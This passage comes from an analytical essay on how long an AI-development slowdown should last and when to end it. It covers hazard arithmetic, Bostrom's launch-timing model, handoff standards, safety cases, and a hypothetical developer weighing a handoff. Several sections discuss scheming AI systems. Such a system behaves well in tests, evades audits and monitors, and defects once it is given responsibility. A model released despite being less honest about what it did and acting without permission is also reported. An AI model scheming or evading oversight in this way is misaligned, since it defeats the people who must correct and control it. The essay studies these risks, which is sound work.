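| 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.54% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 18% | 48% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 11% | 30% | 70% |

A long slowdown therefore needs a far lower monthly hazard than a short one. To keep the total risk below 5%, Alder can accept about 1% a month for its five months, but over a ten-year slowdown the limit is about 0.04% a month, 24 times lower. That limit covers all dangers combined. If harmful acts by the systems, theft, misuse and political collapse each took an equal share, none could exceed about one chance in 10,000 a month. A political collapse is less bad than a disaster because the alignment work already done survives it, but both end the slowdown.

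The hazard probably won't stay constant. It may be highest at the start, when the systems are new and people are still finding holes in the safeguards. If it is 1% a month in the first year and halves every year after that, the ten-year total is 21%, compared with 70% at a constant 1% a month, and more than half of the 21% falls in the first year. The danger from hidden projects would follow the opposite pattern, staying close to zero for years and then rising steeply. A company that pauses for five months faces almost none of this later danger, but its pause ends before its safeguards have had time to improve much.

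Experience alone can't show that the hazard is low enough for a long plan. Even after 250 years (3,000 months) without a disaster, a government could be 95% confident only that the monthly hazard was below 0.1%. It would have to rely on near misses. If a serious incident like July's happened every two months, a monthly hazard of 0.05% would mean that no more than one incident in 1,000 got out of hand, while a hazard of 1% would allow up to one in 50. Nobody knows the real proportion, and the review of the July break-in was not designed to estimate it.

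## How long to wait when each month has a cost

Each extra month of slowdown raises the chance that alignment succeeds, but it also exposes people to another month of the dangers just described. At some point the next month's danger outweighs its benefit, and even a government that could hold a slowdown for decades would then do better to end it.

### The stopping rule

Let S(T) again be the chance that alignment succeeds if the slowdown lasts T months, and let h be the monthly hazard. If a disaster or a collapse ruins everything, a slowdown of T months ends well with probability

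(1 − h)^T × S(T)

Adding a month multiplies (1 − h)^T by 1 − h and raises S(T) to S(T + 1). The extra month is worth having as long as

S(T + 1) / S(T) − 1 > h

The slowdown should continue while the proportional gain in the chance of success from one more month exceeds the monthly hazard, h. (The exact threshold is h / (1 − h), which is almost the same when h is small.) Binder's 2021 model of when to launch superintelligence has the same kind of rule.

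The proportional gain in the chance of success determines how much risk of disaster is worth accepting, because a disaster can only destroy whatever chance there was. Raising the chance from 10% to 12% justifies a risk of up to about 17%, while raising it from 80% to 82% justifies only about 2.4%. People with poor prospects should therefore accept more risk for the same gain in percentage points.

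On the logarithmic curve used earlier, S(T) = ln T / ln 360, one more month raises S by a fraction of about 1 / (T ln T). The best length T therefore satisfies T ln T = 1/h.

| Monthly hazard | Best length (months) | Chance of no disaster or collapse | Chance that alignment succeeds | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 71% | 48% | 34% |
| 1% | 29 | 75% | 57% | 43% |
| 0.54% | 48 | 77% | 66% | 51% |
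| 0.3% | 77 | 79% | 74% | 59% |
| 0.05% | 343 | 84% | 99% | 84% |

The last row means little, because 343 months is almost at the arbitrary 30-year limit of the curve. In the other rows, missing the best length lowers the overall chance of success only slightly. At a 2% hazard, stopping after 12 or 24 months instead of 17 lowers it by about one point. At 0.3%, any length from four to ten years is within two points of the best. A government therefore needs to know whether the hazard is nearer 2% or 0.3%, but not its precise value.

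The rule hardly matters for Alder, which stops after five months because Birch is catching up. On this curve, a sixth month would raise Alder's chance of success by 11%, so the hazard alone would justify stopping after five only if it were above 10% a month. Alder would gain from more time at any hazard in the table.

If alignment consists of three separate problems that must all be solved, the proportional gain from each extra month is three times as large, and the best wait of T months satisfies T ln T = 3/h. That gives about 40 months at a 2% monthly hazard and about 16 years at 0.3%. A harder problem justifies a longer wait here because there is less to lose while the chance of success is still low.

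The rule can mislead when the work has a threshold. In the earlier example of a project that needs exactly 24 months, a government that judged each month separately would stop immediately. It would do better to compare slowdowns of different total lengths, since at a 2% monthly hazard it has a 62% chance of reaching the end of month 24.

The rule also overstates the harm from a collapse that leaves the research intact. If a collapse only halves the chance of success, the rule should give its hazard half weight. For a hazard of 0.54% a month, the best length would then rise from 48 months to about 84.

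### Counting ordinary deaths

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a cost that these calculations leave out, the deaths that occur during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he compares it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, where waiting for a better surgeon may be wise but the patient could die first.

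Bostrom takes a person-affecting standpoint, counting only the interests of people alive now. In a reply to readers, he said he would not necessarily endorse this standpoint overall but thought its implications were worth working out. He left the analysis of humanity's long-run survival for later.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which holds for any x below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the years gained. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

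The more useful version asks when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and λ the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk from AI. For a risk that falls by 10% a year, λ is about 0.105. Life expectancy is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

This is almost the same stopping rule, with ordinary death as the hazard. A death rate of 2.5% a year is about 0.2% a month, comparable to the lower hazards in the first table. The next table gives Bostrom's delays for four rates of safety progress and the risk at which launching becomes optimal under the formula.

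| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when risk reaches | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (slow) | 69% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% (medium) | 19% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% (fast) | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% (very fast) | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

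For starting risks of 20% or 50%, the model's longest waits come when progress in reducing the risk is medium or fast. Very fast progress finishes the work early, and slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting. If a 50% risk of killing everyone shrinks by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, because a year's wait would raise the chance of success by only about 1% while 2.5% of people would die.

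A government following the model would eventually launch as long as safety work continued, because the formula sets the level of risk at which to launch, not a date, and the risk would keep falling towards that level. One reader feared that the government would postpone the launch forever, because each year's calculation would give the same delay.

Bostrom then varies what people value. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years if each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. These changes all affect the best delay less than the rate of safety progress does.

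### Before and after a capable system exists

So far the model assumes that safety improves at one constant rate. Bostrom's fuller model adds the burst of progress that he expects once researchers have a system they could actually launch. He describes four stages after that point, and gives each a duration and a speed:

- For about 0.3 years, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year.
- For the next year, it cuts the risk by 25%.
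- For five more years, it cuts the risk by 5% or 10% a year.
- After that, progress continues at 2% a year.

If the risk is 50% when the system arrives, it falls to about 35% by the end of the first stage and 26% by the end of the second. At that point, the chance of success is still growing by about 10% a year, far above the 2.5% annual death rate. If risk then falls by 5% a year, that growth drops to about 1.8%, below the death rate. Bostrom's best pause in this case is 1.3 years, and the system launches with a one in four chance of catastrophe.

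Many of Bostrom's recommended pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when his assumed stages end. The model therefore supports a short pause mainly because he assumed that rapid progress would be brief, and nobody has measured how long it would last. If the second stage lasted three years instead of one, the best pause in the example would be much longer.

The same assumptions explain Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach a capable system quickly and then pause before launching it. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work cuts it by 5% a year until then. Waiting the five years and then pausing for about nine months brings the risk to 9.4%. If developers could skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years, they would launch four and a half years earlier at a risk of 10.5%. In Bostrom's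 model, avoiding those years of ordinary deaths outweighs the additional percentage point of risk.

The weak point is the assumption that the rapid stages are as productive after a rushed approach as after a careful one. Chen and colleagues' agents could work quickly because people had already built the benchmarks, and OpenAI spent much of its August pause repairing its containment. If the rapid stages depend on preparation, hurrying towards the capability would make the pause less useful.

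Bostrom also models a version in which researchers test the system as they go. The starting risk is unknown and could be anything from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. They launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. When the third stage is slow, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and cuts the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When it is faster, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both results depend on decision-makers acting on the tests and on dangerous systems failing them more often than safe ones, though a scheming system would try to pass.

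### Pauses that go wrong

Any real pause would be imperfect, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways one could do harm. Some would raise the hazard. Development could move to covert projects or less cooperative states, or an exemption for national security could push it into the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ends. Others would reduce the safety gain. Badly written rules could replace real work with box-ticking, and a pause that came too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.

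He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. Each new set of leaders may belong to a group that would benefit from waiting, so they could postpone the launch again. From his standpoint, a permanent ban would mean that everyone now alive eventually dies of something other than AI.

These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds a company spending its own lead relatively attractive, because the pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any lead today is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer and brings more risk of bureaucracy and military control. A strict worldwide ban would leave fewer places for secret development to continue, but it would be the most likely to become permanent and might lead towards a global totalitarian system.

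A reader replied that much of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail, and that a successful pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms and would last until there was a consensus on lifting it. Such a pause would address the worry about explosive progress afterwards, but it would require stricter enforcement and have no fixed end, both of which also worry Bostrom.

### Three objections to the short pause

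Readers on LessWrong and elsewhere mostly accepted the arithmetic but objected to what the calculation includes. The table shows how several changes would affect a case with a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year. The 11-year figure comes from a reader who reprogrammed the model, and the other figures come from the formula above.

| Change to the model | Best delay |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
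| The person has 10 years left to live | None |
| The person has 60 years left to live | 4 years |
| People would live 80 more years without superintelligence | 6.6 years |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 10.8 years |
| People give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations | 11 years |

**Consent.** A critic pointed out that in the surgery comparison, a planner who adds up years of life decides when to operate, and the patient's wishes play no part. Bostrom answered that people can work out the consequences of each choice without settling who should make it. But in his own analysis, people would choose different dates, because the old and the sick gain from an early launch while the young and healthy lose less by waiting.

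People may also want a different delay from the one that is best for them under the model. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström gives his age as 58, so on the model he should prefer an earlier launch than a younger person would. But he calls the case for accelerating AI under present circumstances abhorrent. If a launch needed everyone's agreement, the most cautious people would set the delay, and some would accept no risk at all. A majority vote would give a shorter delay but would still override many people in a decision that could kill them.

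**Future generations.** The person-affecting standpoint gives no weight to the lives that extinction would prevent. One reader illustrated this with two deals. In the first, launching superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone a very long life. In the second, it certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest a very long life. The two deals are equally good under the simple launch-or-never model. Someone who cared even slightly about the future would prefer the second, because the survivors could have descendants, yet most people would find the second deal horrifying. Bostrom replied that he never meant the 97% figure as a judgment of what is acceptable, and that his later models include factors the simple one leaves out. Those later models still give no weight to future people.

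The reader who reprogrammed the model found that a modest concern for the future leads to a much longer delay. In the case in the table, people who gave up 10% of their life expectancy would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Giving up the same share added at least four years to the delay across all the starting risks and rates of progress in Bostrom's basic model.

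How much weight people actually give to the future is disputed. Some readers pointed to governments that plan to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Others replied that birth rates are falling and that countries keep choosing cheap fuel over climate policy. A defender of acceleration also argued that if every possible future person counts, there would be so many of them that everyone alive today would barely matter in comparison. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the view it opposes to Bostrom's own essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. But the 10% example assumes only that people now alive would give up some of a very large gain for future people, not that future people outweigh everyone alive.

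**Longer lives without superintelligence.** If ordinary medicine slowed ageing, fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom accepts this, and says that if people became confident of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, launching superintelligence in 50 years might make sense. When he assumes that the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as a capable system exists, the best pause in his 50% example rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. One reader complained that he calculates the effect of such a breakthrough but never estimates how likely it is.

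Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late. Other readers raised cryonics, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. If it worked and people used it widely, many deaths during a pause would not be final. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that present methods preserve enough for revival, but very few people sign up.

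Another reader doubted that everyone would get the longer lives assumed in the model. If only a few thousand billionaires did, average life expectancy would barely change and there would be little reason to hurry. All these points lengthen the best delay. The strongest reason for a shorter one would be that the period before launch is more dangerous than today. When Bostrom doubles the death rate during the pause, the best wait for a 20% starting risk falls from 1.3 years to under seven months.

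### Weighing AI against other catastrophes

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes the standpoint that Bostrom set aside, considering only whether delaying superintelligence makes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, more or less likely. Its guess is that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving alignment would take 50 years. The paper describes both figures as very uncertain.

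Other risks, such as asteroid strikes, nuclear war and climate change, build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to them. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, the author puts these at about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than the risk alignment research removes each year. If they were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years. New technologies such as engineered viruses are much more dangerous, with a combined risk of about 8% a century, or 0.08% a year. The author rejects delays of hundreds of years because alignment research would eventually remove less risk each year than these technologies add.

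Under the stopping rule, the best delay with these figures is the full 50 years. The chance of success starts at 50% and rises by one point a year, so its proportional growth is never below 1% a year, well above the 0.08% hazard. Other technologies would add a risk of about 4% over the 50 years.

Bostrom's result differs from this one because he counts ordinary deaths, which makes waiting about 30 times as costly, and because he expects safety progress to come in a burst and then fade. The next table combines each view of the cost with each view of progress, always starting from a 50% risk. For Bostrom's stages, it uses the slower version of the third stage.

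| Safety progress | Cost of waiting: ordinary deaths | Cost of waiting: existential catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's burst, then slow progress | 1.3 years | About 85 years |
| One percentage point a year | Launch at once | 50 years |

The best delay is at least 50 years longer if only existential catastrophes count than if ordinary deaths count too, whichever view of progress is right. Changing the view of progress shifts the best delay by about 35 years in the first case and about a year in the second, but it never turns a short wait into a long one. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whose losses matter, and better evidence about alignment would not settle that.

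Whether to count ordinary deaths or only human survival matters less if the slowdown itself is dangerous. Suppose each month carries a 0.3% risk of a disaster as bad as failed alignment, or about 3.5% a year. On Bostrom's stages, the chance of success grows faster than that until the end of the second stage and more slowly afterwards, so even someone who cared only about human survival would end the slowdown after 1.3 years. At 0.05% a month, the same person would wait 6.3 years, while someone counting ordinary deaths would still stop after 1.3. On these assumptions, the moral question affects the best length only if people can keep the monthly risk below about 0.15%.

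## When to end the slowdown

A stopping rule needs an estimate of the chance that alignment has succeeded. The people running a real slowdown may be misled by their test results and can only guess at a rival's progress. They can still decide in advance to end the slowdown on a set date, when the lead runs out, or when the developer meets a certain condition.

### A date, a lead or a condition

If Alder announces in January that it will hand off on 1 June, anyone can check in June whether it did. But the date doesn't depend on the state of the systems, so Alder would hand off on schedule even if they were dangerous.

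Dates are better suited to short waits that a developer repeats for each new model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer use a new version of a model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after it files a fingerprint of the weights with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models, such as those that emerge in long tasks or among many agents, take longer to appear. The auditor would need only the fingerprint and the date to check that the developer had waited.

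Such waits gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of the 60-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require before a new model helps to build later ones. As the title says, superintelligence would arrive about four months later. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Research would continue during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. (Lifland's figure of two weeks for the 14-day rule is the delay to an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research.)

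If the slowdown ends because Alder's lead runs out, the timing depends on Birch. Alder hands off once it has only its reserve left, whether or not its systems are ready. Lifland prefers an international slowdown and would accept something similar to Alder's approach between countries only as a fallback. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would end its pause and develop AI as slowly as it could without losing.

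The end of a slowdown is tied to the safety work only if the slowdown ends when a condition is met. The last of Amodei's five proposed rules sets such a condition. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it would allow the law to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This works only if someone can tell whether the safeguards match the capabilities.

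### When nobody can check the condition

Suppose Alder promises to wait until its systems are trustworthy, but no test can tell a trustworthy system from a scheming one. The evidence in April looks the same as it did in February, so Alder never gets a reason to stop waiting. While its competitor Birch is far behind, another month puts Alder's lead at little risk, and the managers agree to it. Once Birch is close, another month could lose them the lead, and managers who want to go ahead can decide that the existing evidence is good enough. In practice, the slowdown then ends because Alder's lead is running out, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

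If the managers set a review date and plan to proceed unless something has visibly gone wrong, the slowdown will end on that date by default, whether or not the condition for ending it has been met. Governments with no rival close behind could keep waiting, but the slowdown would then last until their agreement collapsed and they lost their lead.

Anthropic's delay runs until January, but Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with the progress by then. Tech Trenches objects that "Anthropic decides what satisfied means". OpenAI also judged for itself when to end its September pause.

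A condition that a company judges for itself can still work if failure is easy to see. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, although the company still hopes to continue training from the same base model. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the tests caught a model that misbehaved during testing, and a scheming model would avoid doing that.

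The measure can also be hard to check. OpenAI wants thresholds that rely mainly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether either had reached the threshold, even before considering their safeguards.

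### The handoff standard

Redwood Research's standard for a handoff concerns later systems as well as the first ones. The first systems must be aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. After the handoff, they have to:

- remain open to correction by the people or institution in charge, without seizing power or killing people;
- align each new generation, and strengthen any skills that would otherwise fall behind;
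- deal with outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned systems or terrorists;
- judge when to advance capabilities and when to hold back.

People can temporarily make up for some weaknesses in AI systems. If the systems were trustworthy at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation of AI was ready to make them.

A small model shows what the standard requires. Suppose the first systems make serious mistakes on 5% of the tasks that nobody can check, and each generation multiplies that rate by r. If r is below 1, errors shrink and the standard is met. If r is above 1, they grow. (All the figures are invented.)

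| r | First systems | Next generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 4% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 6% | 12% | 31% |

The good and bad cases differ by only two percentage points in the first generation of successors, but by about 30 in the tenth. Alder would have to decide before it saw results from the later generations.

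The systems also need time to do this work while staying ahead. Redwood Research uses the word "tax" for the ratio of the research needed to keep each new level of capability trustworthy to the research needed to reach that level. Suppose Alder's systems need three months of capability work to become strong enough to deal with Birch. With a tax of one third, the total is four months, so a one-month reserve is just enough. With a tax of 100%, the total is six months, so Alder would need a three-month reserve unless the systems found ways to gain time. Redwood Research thinks the tax could be negligible or much greater than 100%. It expects the tax to fall as AI labour becomes more plentiful, because research on trustworthiness should benefit more from labour, relative to chips, than capability research does.

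### Evidence that systems meet the standard

Alder could gather some evidence with the tests it built during the pause. It could also rehearse a handoff by having its contained systems train a successor, then comparing them with that successor on tasks whose answers people know. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished Opus 4.8 in a small rehearsal of this kind, but the rehearsal measured how well the successor did on audits, not whether it could align the next model.

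In a rehearsal, Alder would need to grade roughly 700 tasks to tell an error rate of 4% from one of 6% with reasonable confidence. If each took an expert a day, 20 experts would need seven weeks, about a third of the pause.

Alder would learn little from even a perfect result if the systems were scheming. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* mostly assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming, tampered training data, and systems that behave differently because they recognise a test. In an exchange in *how might we safely pass the buck to ai*, one participant imagined a system that plans to do its six-month test tasks safely and to defect once people give it responsibility for creating its successor. That system would have a spotless record until the handoff. The participant was fairly hopeful, because a monitor might detect such a thought, and considered this problem more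 tractable than making a system behave well in situations very different from its training.

Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations that OpenAI has admitted for a first round of assessments, is trying to establish evidence of this kind. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims it will examine:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers.
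- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Good test results and a clean record of internal use are weak evidence unless monitors could detect a schemer's reasoning. So most of the case depends on the last claim and the one about incentives.

Six people will spend four months on the work, which is most of Alder's pause. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the published reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The removed information can include evidence behind a conclusion, so the public may be unable to check some of what Apollo concluded. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

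### Greenblatt's earlier exit plan

Greenblatt proposed a much longer route in a comment on *The Checklist*, in which Anthropic's Sam Bowman outlined what the company would need to get right. Bowman expected that by the time AI systems were broadly superhuman, governments would be heavily involved and Anthropic would have made most of its important decisions. Greenblatt replied that this was not an adequate exit plan, partly because governments would probably ask people like Bowman what to do.

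Greenblatt's own plan has four stages:

1. AI systems greatly speed up research, and people contain them.
2. The systems become about as capable as top human experts, and people still contain them.
3. People rule out serious misalignment, such as scheming, and can relax the containment.
4. People have good reason to trust the systems on everything, including questions where nobody can check the answers.

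He wanted more than three years between the last stage and the point when competition would force anyone to build substantially superhuman AI. The trusted systems would advise on how to use those years, and might recommend a longer delay, emulated minds or a completely different kind of AI.

In this plan the slowdown continues long after the handoff, whereas Alder's ends almost as soon as it hands off. At 30 times human speed, the trusted systems get 90 years of thinking in three years, but only two and a half years of thinking in Alder's one-month reserve. The plans differ because they address different situations. The later essay is mainly about a developer in a rush, and in it Redwood Research says that gaining more time would be highly preferable.

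Another reader asked how people would get trustworthy systems in the first place. Greenblatt replied that there were no amazing proposals, so the main approach was to do huge amounts of research with the AI systems themselves. He admitted this was a weak point, but thought most realistic plans had a gap at least as large. The plan therefore gives a clear condition for ending the slowdown and ample time to meet it, but no reliable way to do so.

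### Safety cases

A safety case can make the condition for ending a slowdown definite. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes applying it to advanced AI and argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

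On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings surprises that make them harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

OpenAI's guidelines are most specific about who can stop a run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers then read the case, and any of them can veto the run. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new finding, such as an unknown security vulnerability, undermines the safety case. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI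 plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set thresholds that block the run.

If each reviewer has a veto, the work stops by default when any of them has doubts, which makes it harder for an unverifiable condition to turn into a deadline. But all the reviewers work for the company, and they may all give in to the pressure when Birch is about to overtake it.

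The guidelines cover training only, and a safety case for a handoff would be much harder to write. During training, a developer can argue that its barriers would hold even if the model were hostile, and can test that claim by trying to break out. A handoff removes those barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the same shift on a smaller scale. The company relies heavily on isolation during research and increasingly on alignment as models get wider access, with a safety review before each stage. By the last stage, the whole case rests on alignment, which has the weakest evidence. Redwood Research says developers would ideally have to make something like a safety case before each increase in capabilities, but thinks this is unlikely to happen.

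### Consensus, a treaty body or a rising ceiling

Other criteria take the decision away from the developer. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Opinion polls could measure public support fairly well. Scientific consensus would be harder to establish, since scientists would be looking at the same ambiguous tests as Alder's staff. They might never agree, or they might agree and be wrong. The median estimate in the February 2026 survey of people in AI safety was a 25% chance of catastrophe, which suggests that any consensus is still a long way off.

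Some politicians don't want the slowdown to end. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

The agreement proposed by MIRI's Technical Governance Team has no fixed end date. It would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk, and an international body would manage the technical limits. That body could wait because it would have no product to sell or rival to beat, but to decide when to end the agreement, it would still need the evidence that Alder lacks.

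In *AI 2040* the slowdown ends gradually, as the two governments raise a shared ceiling on capabilities. OpenAI has since endorsed part of this idea in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), which proposes limits on how far AI can surpass people. The limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and human abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The test at the first threshold would be how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

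Small steps help because each one gives developers a chance to find a fault while they can still correct it. This works for faults that show up early, but a scheming model that waits until it can win would look equally safe at every step until then.

The criteria also differ in what happens when people are unsure. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, so it would continue if it were unsure. Under the Statement, the ban stays in place until scientists are satisfied, so development remains stopped while they are unsure. Amodei would put some of the burden on companies through his fifth rule, but he rejects a general halt. The two positions would lead to the same decision if the evidence were good, but with the evidence Alder is likely to have, the decision would depend on the default.

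### Exits other than handoff

If alignment looks too hard, Alder doesn't have to end its slowdown with a handoff. One possibility is to put enhanced humans in charge, most plausibly people whose brains scientists have emulated on computers, but Alder's pause is years too short for that. Redwood Research also mentions a pause of several decades in which people do the alignment research themselves. It expects both options to be harder to achieve than a handoff.

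Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap includes a military exit from the slowdown. The developer would keep its systems contained and push their abilities towards the highest level at which containment still works. The plan needs the support of a government, which could then use the systems to gain an advantage over its rivals and secure much more time.

Alder could also drop out of the race and let Birch overtake it, which the roadmap calls "self immolation". Alder would pause scaling its systems' capabilities, put all its resources into safety, and give the results to whoever was going to hand off. Accepting this loss would also show governments and competitors that Alder took the danger seriously. The main weakness is that Birch might ignore the results or apply them badly. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this objection is also a convenient excuse for a company that wants to stay ahead. They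 think chief executives are very unlikely to drop out, but find it quite plausible that doing so will look obviously right in hindsight.

### A lead that runs out with mixed evidence

On 1 June, Alder has one month of lead left. Its newest systems have passed every audit and done well on research tasks with known answers. Two earlier versions turned out to be schemers, and the audits missed some of the misaligned models that a test team had built to fool them.

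Alder's safety team estimates that each training attempt has a 50% chance of producing a schemer and that the audits miss 20% of schemers. By the earlier formula, this gives a 17% chance that the new systems are scheming. The dissenting report estimates that 90% of attempts produce schemers and that the audits would miss half of them, which gives 82%. Both estimates are consistent with the records.

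Suppose a handoff to schemers always fails. A handoff to systems that aren't scheming succeeds 90% of the time if Alder has a month in reserve (Redwood Research's guess) and 70% if it doesn't. If Birch overtakes Alder, things go well 50% of the time if Birch uses Alder's safety results and 40% if it doesn't. Alder could also spend its last month on a new audit, independent of the others. The team estimates that this audit would catch 80% of schemers, and the dissenter estimates half. If it caught one, Alder would give its results to Birch, which would use them. All the figures except the 90% are invented.

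| What Alder does | Chance of success, safety team's estimate | Chance of success, dissenter's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off now | 75% | 16% |
| Spends the reserve on a new audit, then hands off if the systems pass | 65% | 33% |
| Lets Birch overtake, and Birch uses its results | 50% | 50% |
| Lets Birch overtake, and Birch ignores them | 40% | 40% |

If the safety team is right, Alder should hand off. If the dissenter is right, it should let Birch overtake, even if Birch ignores everything it has learned. An Alder that gave the team a 60% chance of being right would find almost no difference between handing off, waiting for the audit, and passing on results that Birch would use. All three would have a chance of success between 50% and 52%. So the decision would depend mostly on the criterion Alder had adopted beforehand:

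| Criterion | What Alder does on 1 June |
|---|---|
| A date of 1 June | Hands off |
| The end of the lead, less a reserve | Hands off |
| The handoff standard | Can't show that its systems meet it, but may hand off anyway because it can't buy more time |
| Greenblatt's earlier plan | Keeps the systems contained and uses them to seek years of extra time |
| A safety case with vetoes | Holds, because one reviewer sides with the dissenter |
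| The *Statement on Superintelligence* | Does not let its systems build superintelligence, because scientists disagree |
| MIRI's treaty body | Waits for the body's decision, while Birch is under the same limits |
| A rising ceiling | Stays at its present level until the governments raise the limit for everyone |

Alder can wait safely under the last three options only because they would also restrain Birch. A veto binds Alder alone, so if its reviewers stop the handoff and nothing else changes, Birch overtakes it in July. The reviewers should therefore compare the risk of handing off with the risk of leaving the handoff to Birch, not with zero risk. Alder can improve the second option before June by giving Birch its methods early and helping to test them, which could raise the 40% in the table to 50%.
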